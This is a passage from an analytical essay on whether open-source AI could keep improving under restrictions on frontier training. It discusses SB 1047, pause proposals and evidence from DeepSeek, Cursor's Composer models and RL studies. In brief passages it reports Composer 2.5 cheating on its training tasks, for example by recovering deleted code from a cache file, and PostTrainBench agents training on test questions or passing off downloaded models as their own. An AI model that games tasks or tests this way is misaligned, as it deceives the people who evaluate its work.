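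Later amendments removed the perjury penalty and the state body, and limited the regulation of fine-tuning to runs costing at least $10 million. Developers still had to take reasonable care, which Mowshowitz notes ordinary negligence law already requires of them. The bill would still have added fines. The fine for a first violation that caused serious harm could have reached 10% of the cost of the training compute, or $10 million on a $100 million run. A cautious legal department would have had some reason to hesitate, though less than Ng feared.

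### A freeze or a chilling effect

Most of these critics predicted something milder than a freeze. In April 2024, Howard warned in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* that researchers would censor themselves, startups would face new costs and established companies would gain power. Mozilla (2024) wrote of "serious harms" to the open-source ecosystem. Ng expected some teams to hold back and others to hire lawyers. These effects would mean fewer or later releases, but developers of derivatives could keep working as long as some good base models still appeared.

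Two months later Howard made the much stronger claim that the bill would "entirely block all large open source model development" if legislators rewrote it to cover base models. Anyone can fine-tune a published model into something else within hours, he reasoned, so no developer could promise in advance that it was safe. He wanted the law to regulate deployment, meaning the systems people build with a model, and not the release of weights. As drafted, he argued, the bill would cover almost no large models, because it defined artificial intelligence as something that works out how to influence its surroundings, while a base model only predicts missing words. He later added a note reporting that a California legislative committee had told him the definition was always meant for systems.

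Only the AI Alliance used the word "freeze", writing that the bill "seems intended to freeze open-source AI development at the 2024 level". But the Alliance also conceded that no openly available model had reached 10²⁶ operations. The draft it opposed also covered models of similar performance, judged by benchmarks that the bill did not define, so developers could not have relied on more efficient training to stay outside it. That draft might have limited how capable an open model could become before the duties applied. By August 2024 the bill no longer included the performance test. Under the final version, companies could have gone on publishing models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations without any of the bill's duties, and because algorithmic efficiency rises, they could have got more capability each year from the same number of operations. At worst, that version would have frozen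 the size of open training runs while the models' capability kept growing.

In 2026, defenders of open weights faced a possible outright ban, but they still claimed less than the Alliance had. In *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, Lambert and Xu call open-weight models the only counterweight to a duopoly of Anthropic and OpenAI. They predict that American limits would have a "chilling effect" on education, innovation and competition, and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. That last prediction assumes that Chinese laboratories would keep publishing models. On this view, open-source AI would continue, but the United States would lose its place in it.

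### The lock-in argument

By September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and SpaceXAI had all said they supported some kind of slowdown. Smaller companies suspected them of protecting their lead, as NPR's Bobby Allyn reported in NEPM's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026). David Bellamy is a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, which develops open-source AI tools with backing from the United Arab Emirates. He estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. He argued that whoever had the strongest model at the time of an industry-wide freeze would dominate the market.

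Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, told NPR that a "blanket, privately coordinated slowdown" would lock in the advantage of the few labs with the most computing power, capital and distribution. Cohere competes with those labs. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, also said that rivals who could no longer compete on quality would have to sell themselves to the leaders or close. Four consumers who share this fear have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow development.

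Lock-in is about relative position, so it could happen even if open models kept improving. Suppose post-training made every existing model 10% better each year after a freeze. Open models would improve, but closed ones would stay just as far ahead. The leaders might even widen their lead because, as Howard argued in 2023, a company with full access to a strong model can use it to improve its data and training methods, while its products bring in more data from users.

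Much depends on which developers the restriction applies to. If it capped only the largest training runs, everyone below the cap could catch up to it, and open developers would gain on the leaders. Bellamy's prediction requires a freeze that also stops the followers, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the best-known advocate of slowing down, has not asked for one. In an outline for legislation published on 30 November 2026, he called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he proposed compulsory risk assessments and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic had also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Such delays would slightly narrow a six-month gap if the smaller labs kept working. If the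 same law also covered the smaller labs, its fixed costs would be a greater burden for them.

### The continuation argument

1. Nobody can recall weights after publication, a point that *Beyond the Binary* (2026) counts among the main risks of open models. (Empirical.)
2. Most work on those weights stays lawful, because it uses far less compute than the thresholds in most proposals. (Legal, and dependent on the rule.)
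3. Even without new training, "existing models will continue to get more powerful as hardware improves", as Nora Belrose writes in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), and people also keep finding better ways to train and use them. (Empirical.)
4. Together these gains amount to real progress. (Partly empirical, partly a matter of what counts as progress.)

While defending SB 1047, Mowshowitz said it was false that the bill might apply retroactively to existing models, except for one or two that might conceivably have cost more than $100 million to train. Regulators could not lower the bill's cost thresholds, and he expected 10²⁶ operations to cost less than $100 million by 2027. From then on, as computing got cheaper, anyone with a fixed budget below $100 million could have trained larger and larger models without the bill covering them.

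In *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten writes that he had assumed the worst about SB 1047 until Mowshowitz's reading of it changed his mind. People on Twitter had told him that the bill would ban open-source AI, or even all AI, but it actually covered models slightly larger than any that existed then. This is good evidence that SB 1047 would have left derivative work alone, but little evidence of how much such work could achieve. Mowshowitz did not try to predict what would happen if there were no new base models at all.

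Belrose did discuss what would happen during a pause. She opposed one, and continued progress was among her reasons. Most pause proposals of the time left chip development alone. A language model gives better answers when it produces many ideas, compares them and checks its own work, but this takes more computation, and better chips make it cheaper. She assumed that the price-performance of GPUs would keep doubling every two and a half years, as it had between 2006 and 2021:

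- after 10 years, 4 doublings: 2⁴ = 16 times as much computation for the same money
- after 20 years, 8 doublings: 2⁸ = 256 times as much

Ten years into a pause, then, someone could run an unchanged model sixteen times on a problem for the original price of one attempt. Belrose does not estimate how much the answers would improve. The gain would depend on the problem, since extra attempts help most when the user can tell which answer is right. She also expected laboratories to exploit loopholes in the definition of a frontier model, for example by training models that have fewer parameters than GPT-4 but use them more efficiently. Those would be new base models, so they are a possible way around a restriction and have little bearing on what people could do with old weights. The essay does not discuss open-source developers specifically. They would benefit from cheaper chips like everyone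 else, unless governments restricted the chips themselves, as in the Berkeley professors' hardwired pause.

Elsewhere in the same essay, Belrose comes closer to the freeze argument. She wrote that a pause would force safety researchers to test their ideas on models no more powerful than GPT-4, and she expected their field to stagnate. She thought this had happened before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, because researchers with no general models to study produced mostly theory. If safety research can stagnate when it is limited to old models, open-source development could too. Both of her predictions could come true, because a model can become much cheaper to use while researchers have less and less to learn from it.

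danielms (2026) also expects open-source AI to continue, but wants governments to stop frontier AI development. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, posted in November 2026, argues that this "does not require banning open weight models". The author, who works for a company that serves such models, fears recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop ever more powerful successors. According to the post, current open-weight models are not intelligent enough and cannot work for long enough to do this, and laboratories outside the frontier lack the computing power.

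That case for leaving open weights alone assumes that open models won't advance very far. danielms relies on the cost of large-scale training, just as the freeze argument does, and would let people keep old models partly because they can't turn them into frontier ones. The bill mentioned in the post, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would restrict some open development too. As Landes notes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, its pause depends on training compute, so it would stop new open models the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

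### Who wants which argument to be true

Support for open source doesn't determine which argument a person uses. Howard has warned more often than most that regulation would cripple open models, yet in 2023 he also argued that governments could not enforce limits on training compute, because people around the world could link their computers and train a model together. He wrote that the graphics chips in gaming machines then had more total capacity than those used for AI, although data centres built since may have changed that. He admitted that organising such an effort would be difficult. If it worked, volunteers could produce base models themselves, which would undercut the freeze argument's claim that they depend on large companies.

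The same resilience can alarm supporters of a pause. Mcmurchie (2026), in *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, argues that models which are safe today will be easy to jailbreak in ten years, while instructions for a biological weapon will be just as deadly. Later safety improvements would not protect the copies already in circulation. Someone who shares this fear has reason to want limits on post-training as well, like those in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty.

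Others who favour a ban on scaling would tolerate continued progress so that the ban could start early. *We're not ready*, part of an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of pausing, supports such a ban even if it does nothing about hardware, algorithmic efficiency or post-training, though its writer has "very low confidence" in that judgement. Opponents of a pause see the accumulated progress as a danger, because laboratories could use all the chips and methods developed during the ban at once when it ends. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes the worry that a pause would replace gradual progress with sudden progress, which leaves less time to find and fix mistakes.

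The companies don't split into two clear camps either. In July 2026 Nvidia organised an open letter against limits on open-weight models. According to Masnick's (2026) *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, OpenAI and Google, which sell closed models, signed it a few days late. Anthropic did not sign but said it also opposed a ban. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander is neutral. He thinks open-weight AI probably won't be sustainable in the long run and would rather wait and see than put political effort into banning it. If he is right, new open models could stop appearing without any law, and it would be a mistake to blame a later freeze entirely on a restriction.

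Part of the disagreement is about values, so better evidence won't settle it. When the FRONTIER Act drew the familiar charge that it would kill open source, Zvi Mowshowitz replied that no bill can deal with catastrophic risks and also guarantee everyone the right to publish any open model whatever the government finds. Two people could agree exactly on how many releases a law would prevent and still disagree about whether preventing them was the law's purpose or the damage it did.

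### The facts in dispute

The rest of the disagreement is about facts that people can investigate:

1. How much can later training, better software and more computation per answer add to a base model that never changes? The freeze argument requires these gains to level off early, and the continuation argument requires them to keep accumulating.
2. Which knowledge and abilities must a model acquire in pretraining? If developers can add recent facts, new languages and longer memory afterwards at a modest cost, old weights will age slowly.
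3. Would methods keep improving if nobody trained large new models? Independent developers might take over that research, or they might depend on techniques and teacher models from the laboratories that the law had stopped.
4. Do people who build derivatives need each new base model, or do they merely prefer it? Developers who abandon an old model as soon as a better one appears may not have exhausted the old one.
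5. Which developers would stop publishing under a given rule, and would anyone replace them? Chinese laboratories, governments, mid-sized companies and networks of volunteers are all candidates, and the answer could differ for each.
6. Is the distance between open and closed models growing or shrinking? Hedlin believes that it is narrowing and danielms that it is probably widening. If closed laboratories keep training while open releases stop, open models could improve every year and still fall further behind.

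## How far can an existing base model be improved?

To find out how much an old base model can still gain, researchers keep its first training run fixed and change only what happens afterwards. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed early attempts. Developers had fine-tuned finished models to use a web browser, prompted them to reason step by step, or run them many times on one question and picked the best answer. Gains on different tests are hard to compare, because ten points on a mathematics exam may mean more or less than ten points on a quiz. The survey therefore converted each gain into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain:

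compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

C is the training compute of the original model, and C′ is the compute that a model without the improvement would have needed to match the improved model's score. For example, developers fine-tuned Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It then beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain (C′/C) was more than 20. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% as much compute as Toolformer's original training.

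| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times higher |
| Picking the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |
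| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned technical text | About 5 in science and engineering, over 67 in mathematics | About 10% | Unchanged |
| Training to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other language tests | About 0.31% | Unchanged |

These numbers don't measure general progress. The 3,900-fold figure in the InstructGPT row, for example, covers only how well a model follows instructions, while training with 3,900 times as much compute would improve almost everything a model does. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, had little confidence in any single estimate, and didn't know how large the combined gain from the techniques would be. Multiplying the gains would be a mistake, because several techniques correct the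 same weakness.

The survey is now mainly useful for its unit of measurement. Its examples date from around GPT-3 and GPT-4, when developers prompted models to reason step by step. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. This produces larger gains, but for the strongest models it costs far more than the survey's typical figure of under 1% of the original training cost.

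### One year of work on DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek spent the year after V3's release improving models built on the same base. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the first big step, in which the company trained the V3 base with reinforcement learning alone to make a model called R1-Zero. A program rewarded correct final answers and the right format, and the training used no worked solutions written by people. The model's first-attempt score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

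That comparison slightly overstates the gain from reinforcement learning, because a raw base model is bad at taking exams. A fairer comparison is between R1, the finished version, and the ordinary V3 chat model, which came from the same base. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME and V3 scored 39.2%. The gain was much smaller on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, where R1 scored 30.1% and V3 scored 24.9%. Reinforcement learning made the model much better at working things out but taught it few new facts.

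In a later version of the paper, published in Nature, DeepSeek reported that training R1 from V3 took about 147,000 GPU-hours, at an estimated cost of $294,000. Pretraining V3 had taken about 2.66 million GPU-hours, so R1 added roughly 5.5% to that compute.

For V3.1, released in August 2025, DeepSeek first continued pretraining on the 840 billion tokens already mentioned, mostly to help the model handle long documents. For V3.2, it trained on another 944 billion tokens while changing how the model reads long inputs, so that each token attends to a selected few earlier tokens instead of all of them. The two rounds total about 1.8 trillion tokens, or 12% of the original 14.8 trillion. DeepSeek then spent the equivalent of more than 10% of the pretraining cost on V3.2's post-training.

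| Model built on the V3 base | Released | GPQA Diamond (science questions) | SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | 59.1% | 42.0% |
| R1 | January 2025 | 71.5% | 49.2% |
| R1, updated | May 2025 | 81.0% | 57.6% |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | 80.1% | 66.0% |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | 82.4% | 73.1% |

Models built on this base model gained 22 points on hard science questions in five months and then barely improved, even though DeepSeek kept adding training. Higher scores were possible, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored above 90% on the same test. The software scores kept rising for at least a year. The gain from the updated R1 in May to V3.1 in August was larger than the table suggests, because DeepSeek changed its testing software between the two and the updated R1 scored only 44.6% with the new software. These are DeepSeek's own measurements, and a different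 training method might have raised the science scores further.

### Composer 2 and the shrinking share of the base

Unlike DeepSeek, which knew its own base model thoroughly, Cursor, an American company that sells an AI code editor, started from another company's model. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how it built a coding model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Cursor first continued pretraining on text that was mostly code. It then ran reinforcement learning on programming tasks inside a copy of its own product, so that the model trained with the same tools it would have when customers used it.

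| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | 36.0% | 65.1% | 47.3% |
| Kimi K2.5, as Moonshot reported | – | 73.0% | 50.8% |
| Composer 2 | 61.3% | 73.7% | 61.7% |

Composer 2's improvement varies widely by test. The 25-point gain on CursorBench, whose tasks come from the working sessions of Cursor's own engineers, partly reflects how well the model fits Cursor's software. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 is less than a point above the score Moonshot reported for Kimi K2.5. The gain on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, is at least 11 points by either measure and is probably the best single estimate. These gains came on top of Moonshot's own post-training, so the total improvement over the raw base model must be larger.

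Cursor preferred a private test because public benchmarks often leak into training data, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*. The report says OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores after finding that leading models could reproduce some of the solutions from memory. Such leaks are also a reason for caution about DeepSeek's software scores. But outsiders can't check Cursor's private test, and Cursor had an interest in the result.

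A second round of training on the same base model still helped. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the new model, released in May 2026, started from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint as Composer 2 and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks. In some of these tasks, an AI agent deleted a feature from a working program, and the model had to restore it so that the program's tests passed. By Cursor's figures, Composer 2.5 scored 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual, six points above Composer 2, and 69.3% on Terminal-Bench, almost eight points above. Artificial Analysis, an outside testing company, ranked it third on its index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

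Cursor built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi but did not mention this prominently at launch, and users worked it out themselves. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, then said that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the compute used to train the finished model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). For Composer 2.5, Cursor's product page lists the share from its own additional training as 85%, leaving 15% for the base. Moonshot has given no figure, but it also described Cursor's reinforcement learning as "high-compute" in a statement reposted by Willison (2026).

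These shares are almost the reverse of Howard's figure of more than 99% for the base model. His figure did fit the models of his time. Six months after he wrote, the ordinary post-training of DeepSeek-V3 took about 5,000 of the model's 2.79 million GPU-hours, or 0.2%.

| Model | Work done after the base, compared with the base itself |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, chat version | About 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 5.5% |
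| Olmo 3 Think, 32 billion parameters | About 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | More than 20%, including continued pretraining |
| Composer 2 | About 300% |
| Composer 2.5 | About 570% |

Cursor's figures deserve some suspicion. It gave the first while answering complaints that it had hidden its use of Moonshot's model, and it hasn't explained what it counted. Generating attempts for reinforcement learning takes a lot of computing, and so do failed experiments. If Cursor included either but left the equivalent out of Moonshot's total, its own share would look too large. But even if the true ratio is only half of what Cursor claims, Cursor used more computing to turn the base model into Composer 2 than Moonshot used to make the base model.

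A ratio this large matters for the law. Moonshot reported training Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens and adding about 15 trillion more for K2.5. The usual rule of thumb puts the total at 6 × (32 × 10⁹ active parameters) × (30.5 × 10¹² tokens), or roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Cursor's additional training would then come to about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations for Composer 2 and 3.3 × 10²⁵ for Composer 2.5. The Composer 2 figure is about nine times the European threshold at which a modifier becomes a provider, and it exceeds the 10²⁵ line in the Sanders and Casar bill whether or not the original run counts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would allow less than a hundredth of it.

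The continuation argument depends on the assumption that work on old weights stays lawful because it uses little compute. Adapters and most fine-tunes do use little compute, but Composer 2, the clearest case of an outside company bringing an open base model close to the best closed ones, did not. A strict limit on training compute would therefore rule out the largest improvements while still allowing those that need little compute.

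Composer 2 also shows how much a model can gain from specialisation. Its developers told Sequoia Capital, in *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, that a model's weights have a finite capacity, and that using all of it for software engineering makes the model better at that work and cheaper to run. The technical report gives benchmark results only for coding, so they don't show whether Composer 2 lost ability in other areas. If developers could no longer train new base models, they might produce a good specialist for every profession without producing a better generalist.

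### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Some researchers doubt that reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities. They think the base model can already solve the same problems, but only rarely, and that the training makes it solve them reliably. If they are right, the base model sets a fixed limit on how much this training can improve it, as the freeze argument requires.

Researchers test this by giving a model many attempts at the same problem. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try,

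pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first 10% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the first 90% of the time but never solves the second. Their average scores are:

| Attempts (k) | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 10 | 42% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The trained model is far better for anyone who wants one good answer, but the base model can solve more of the test problems if someone is willing to sort through a hundred attempts.

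In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used mathematics, programming and visual reasoning problems to compare base models with versions trained further by reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The trained models rarely solved a problem that their base models could not. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger one, did enable models to solve problems that they had previously failed even with many attempts.

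High pass@k scores can be misleading when answers are easy to guess. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues read the base models' reasoning on the hardest problems and found at least one sound attempt for most of them, which suggests that luck doesn't explain the whole result. The reversal also appeared in the programming tests, where lucky guesses are much less likely.

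Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) replied within weeks in *ProRL*, arguing that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and trained on too narrow a range of problems. They took a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had already learned from R1 and trained it for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. On some puzzles, the original model failed at every number of attempts they tested, while the trained version usually succeeded. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On several mathematics tests, where it was already strong, pass@128 stayed flat or fell, much as Yue and colleagues had found.

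Cursor reported the same kind of growth in a much larger model, Composer 2. During reinforcement learning, the model's average score and its best score among K attempts both rose on held-out tasks. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* concludes that the training did more than reweight solutions the model already had. However, the base models in Yue and colleagues' experiments often overtook their trained versions only after a great many attempts, so a rising best-of-K score rules out mere reweighting only if K is large. Cursor's model had also just gone through continued pretraining on code, which may have left it with more half-learned skills for reinforcement learning to develop.

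The two sets of results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Short training on familiar mathematics mostly makes a model more reliable. Long training on varied tasks can add skills, especially ones that pretraining hardly touched, such as solving unfamiliar puzzles or using software tools over long sessions. Reinforcement learning needs an occasional success to reward, so it can't improve a base model on a task if the model never solves any version of it. A better base model succeeds more often, which gives the training more to reward.

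The dispute also matters less in practice than in theory. A program can pick out the one correct proof from a hundred attempts, but nobody can easily check a hundred business plans. For work like that, getting a model to succeed reliably where it used to succeed only rarely is real progress, even if the base model already had the ability.

### Where reinforcement learning levels off

Even if reinforcement learning adds ability, it could run out. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how scores rise as a run gets longer. An S-shaped curve fitted the results well:

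score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the score before training, A is the ceiling, C is the compute spent so far, and M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. B controls how steep the curve is.

With M at 1,000 GPU-hours and B equal to 1, a model that starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60% would score 40% after 1,000 GPU-hours, 56% after 10,000, and just under 60% after 100,000. The last 90,000 hours would add about three percentage points.

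The researchers could predict the rest of a run by fitting the curve to its early part, and they did this for a run of 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters. Some changes to the recipe raised the ceiling, while others only helped the model reach it sooner. A larger base model had a much higher ceiling, and it passed the smaller model's best score with about a sixth of the compute. This is strong evidence that the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve, at least for a given recipe and set of problems.

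That last condition leaves developers some room, because a model that has nothing left to learn from problems it already solves can start improving again on harder ones. Cursor reports that its model began to get most of its tasks right during the second round, so the company selected and created harder ones throughout the run. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes a way to make longer, harder problems without writing new ones, by combining existing mathematics problems. After ordinary training on 12,000 problems, a further stage on pairs of combined problems raised the score on the 2024 AIME by 9.7 points. Another stage, with three problems combined, brought a smaller gain of 2.0 points overall.

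Composer 2.5 learned to cheat on some of the harder synthetic tasks it was trained on. In one case it reconstructed a deleted function from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled Java code to recover a missing interface. To keep training an old model, developers have to keep inventing tasks that it can't yet do and can't cheat on, which takes skilled people as well as computing power.

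Continued pretraining can also give reinforcement learning a better starting point. Cursor tested this by giving three copies of a smaller Qwen model small, medium and large amounts of continued pretraining on code, followed by the same reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better also ended with higher rewards. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush gives this finding as a reason for training in two phases. However, prediction error in Cursor's continued pretraining fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of training, so each equal improvement took several times as much training as the one before.

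Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute, and expects "a major leap in model capability". The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model* puts the increase at ten to twenty times the compute of earlier Cursor models. SpaceX has bought the company behind Cursor, which now has access to an enormous data centre and may have commercial reasons to stop depending on a Chinese model. The choice therefore doesn't prove that Kimi K2.5 could not be improved further, but it does suggest that a company with good data on the question, and enough money for either approach, expected more from a new base.

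### What ten hours on one GPU can do

Few people who build on open weights have a budget like Cursor's. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI agents could improve small base models with very few resources. The agents had ten hours, one H100 GPU and internet access to raise a model's score on a particular test, and they had to find their own data and write their own training code. The experiment covered four base models with between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and seven tests, from school arithmetic to medical advice.

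In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach the base version of Google's Gemma 3 4B to write short Python functions. The agent downloaded a public dataset, filtered out material that resembled the test, and started training adapters on 203,000 examples. This took too long, and the agent lost almost six hours. It then cut the set to 20,000 examples, which raised the score from zero to 28.7%, and a last attempt with 30,000 reached 37.3%. The agent cost $4.62 to run, and Rank and colleagues estimate that renting the GPU at current prices adds at most $30.

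In March 2026, the base models trained by the best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untouched base models and 51.1% for the versions post-trained by their makers. Much of that gain came from learning the expected format, since the base models scored 18.1% when given a few solved examples and no training. The agents did better on narrow goals. One agent, training only for a test of calling software functions, brought Gemma 3 4B to 89%, while Google's own version, trained as a general assistant, scored 67%.

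Some agents also cheated by training on the test questions or downloading a finished model and submitting it as their own. The researchers used another AI model to detect this and gave those runs the base model's score.

Eight months later the base models were the same and the results were much better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives scores for one of the four, Qwen3 4B:

| Who post-trained Qwen3 4B | Average | Function calling | School arithmetic | Competition mathematics | Creative writing |
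|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (base model) | 4.5% | 0% | 21.1% | – | 0.4% |
| Agent using Kimi K3 | 30.3% | 0% | 76.4% | 18.9% | 28.5% |
| Agent using Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.8% | 47.0% | 51.5% | 16.7% | 37.2% |
| Agent using GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.5% | 93.5% | 75.0% | 15.0% | 13.6% |
| Alibaba (official version) | 44.8% | 84.0% | 82.2% | 26.7% | 49.2% |

The best agent closed almost four-fifths of the gap between the base model and Alibaba's version. The March average covered four models, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but the improvement is clear. Results in creative writing and competition mathematics are still well behind. Other groups improved results by organising the agents' work better. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several such systems, including one that records an agent's data experiments in a tree and another that generates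 training data to address diagnosed weaknesses.

This is good evidence for part of the continuation argument, since better methods got more out of the same weights. But the agents themselves run on newer models, and under a worldwide halt they would stop improving too. Existing agents would keep working, and because Kimi K3 has open weights, open-source developers could go on using it for this purpose without any company's permission. The evidence is also limited because nearly all of the agents' progress was catching up with post-training that Alibaba, Google and others had already done. They surpassed it on only a few narrow tests.

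### Who can pay for the larger gains

The price of improving an existing model ranges from less than a restaurant meal for two to more than most companies could spend. The estimates below cover computing for the final runs only:

| Work | Size of the model | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| One PostTrainBench run | 1.7 to 4 billion parameters | Up to $30 |
| ProRL, about 16,000 GPU-hours | 1.5 billion | $40,000 to $48,000 |
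| R1, from the V3 base | 671 billion | $294,000 |
| Continued pretraining for V3.1 | 671 billion | About $300,000 |
| Post-training of V3.2 | 671 billion | Over $530,000 |
| Cursor's additional training for Composer 2 | 1.04 trillion | Tens of millions of dollars |

The ProRL figure uses the rental price of $2.50 to $3 an hour that Rank and colleagues assumed. The two later DeepSeek figures use the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed when it priced V3's pretraining. The last figure comes from the estimate of 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, assuming an H100 runs at about 40% of its peak speed. Cursor used newer and more efficient chips, so it may have paid much less, though probably not as little as DeepSeek.

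Actual budgets also have to cover experiments. At the Olmo team's ratio of ten to one, R1 would have cost around $3 million. Reinforcement learning on software also needs environments where the model can practise. Cursor built a system that runs hundreds of thousands of small virtual computers in each cluster and can start more than 500 a second, and it spread the training of Composer 2 over three GPU regions and four CPU regions. The largest laboratories work at a larger scale still. SemiAnalysis' *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* says that OpenAI and Nvidia were referring only to reinforcement learning when they spoke of training GPT-5.5 on a cluster of 100,000 chips, and that the run never reached that size.

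A hobbyist can make a small model much better at one task, and a university group can afford a long experiment on a model with one or two billion parameters. A start-up, a national laboratory or a well-funded non-profit could make an improvement like R1. Composer 2 required a company with a popular product, which also provided realistic tasks and a reason to keep the result private. Cursor offers the model through its editor and has not published the weights, so open-source developers have a detailed technical report but no new model to build on.

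Smaller developers can get some of the benefit by distillation. DeepSeek used R1 to produce about 800,000 training examples and fine-tuned several existing open models on them. One of these, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME. When DeepSeek instead applied large-scale reinforcement learning directly to the same Qwen base, the model scored only 47.0%, at much greater expense. An organisation that pays for a strong open reasoning model can therefore improve many weaker ones cheaply, including some older ones. If teacher models stopped improving, developers could still use R1 and its successors to bring small models closer to them, but somebody would have to pay for larger-scale reinforcement learning to surpass the best of them.

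## What goes out of date or stays out of reach without a new base model?

A year of further training greatly improved the DeepSeek-V3 base at mathematics and software, but the reinforcement learning that produced R1 added few new facts. Most of a model's factual knowledge comes from pretraining and goes out of date as the world changes. Other limits, such as the maximum length of document a model can process, don't get worse with time, and developers can usually lift them with extra training. A few, such as the number of parameters, are so closely tied to the first training run that changing them costs nearly as much as starting again.

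### Knowledge stops at the training cutoff

A model's training cutoff is the date of the newest text in its pretraining data. The cutoff's effect is clearest in programming, because a program fails at once if it calls a function that doesn't exist. Programmers build on libraries, which are packages of ready-made functions, and new versions often add, change or remove functions.

Models fall behind even on changes made before their training cutoff, because the training text contains far more examples of old habits than new ones. *RustEvo^2* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has an April 2024 cutoff, wrote code in an older and less safe style, although a better function had been available well before that date. Telling a model which version to write for doesn't seem to help. In the tests for *LibEvoBench* (2026), adding the library's version to the prompt made no measurable difference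 for any family of models.

### A library the model has never seen

The Python library ndonnx, which builds models in a standard file format for neural networks, first appeared in June 2024. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To See is Not to Master*, used it to compare ways of teaching a model something new. They wrote 169 programming tasks for the version of December 2025, which has 179 functions. The average task needs four or five of them. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open-weight model:

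| Help the model received | Tasks solved in one attempt |
|---|---|
| None | 23.4% |
| Documentation chosen by a search program | 28.4% |
| Worked examples chosen by a search program | 41.9% |
| Documentation for exactly the right functions | 52.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the library's source code | 19.8% |
| Fine-tuning on 20,000 practice problems | 48.0% |
| The same fine-tuning, plus documentation for exactly the right functions | 56.4% |

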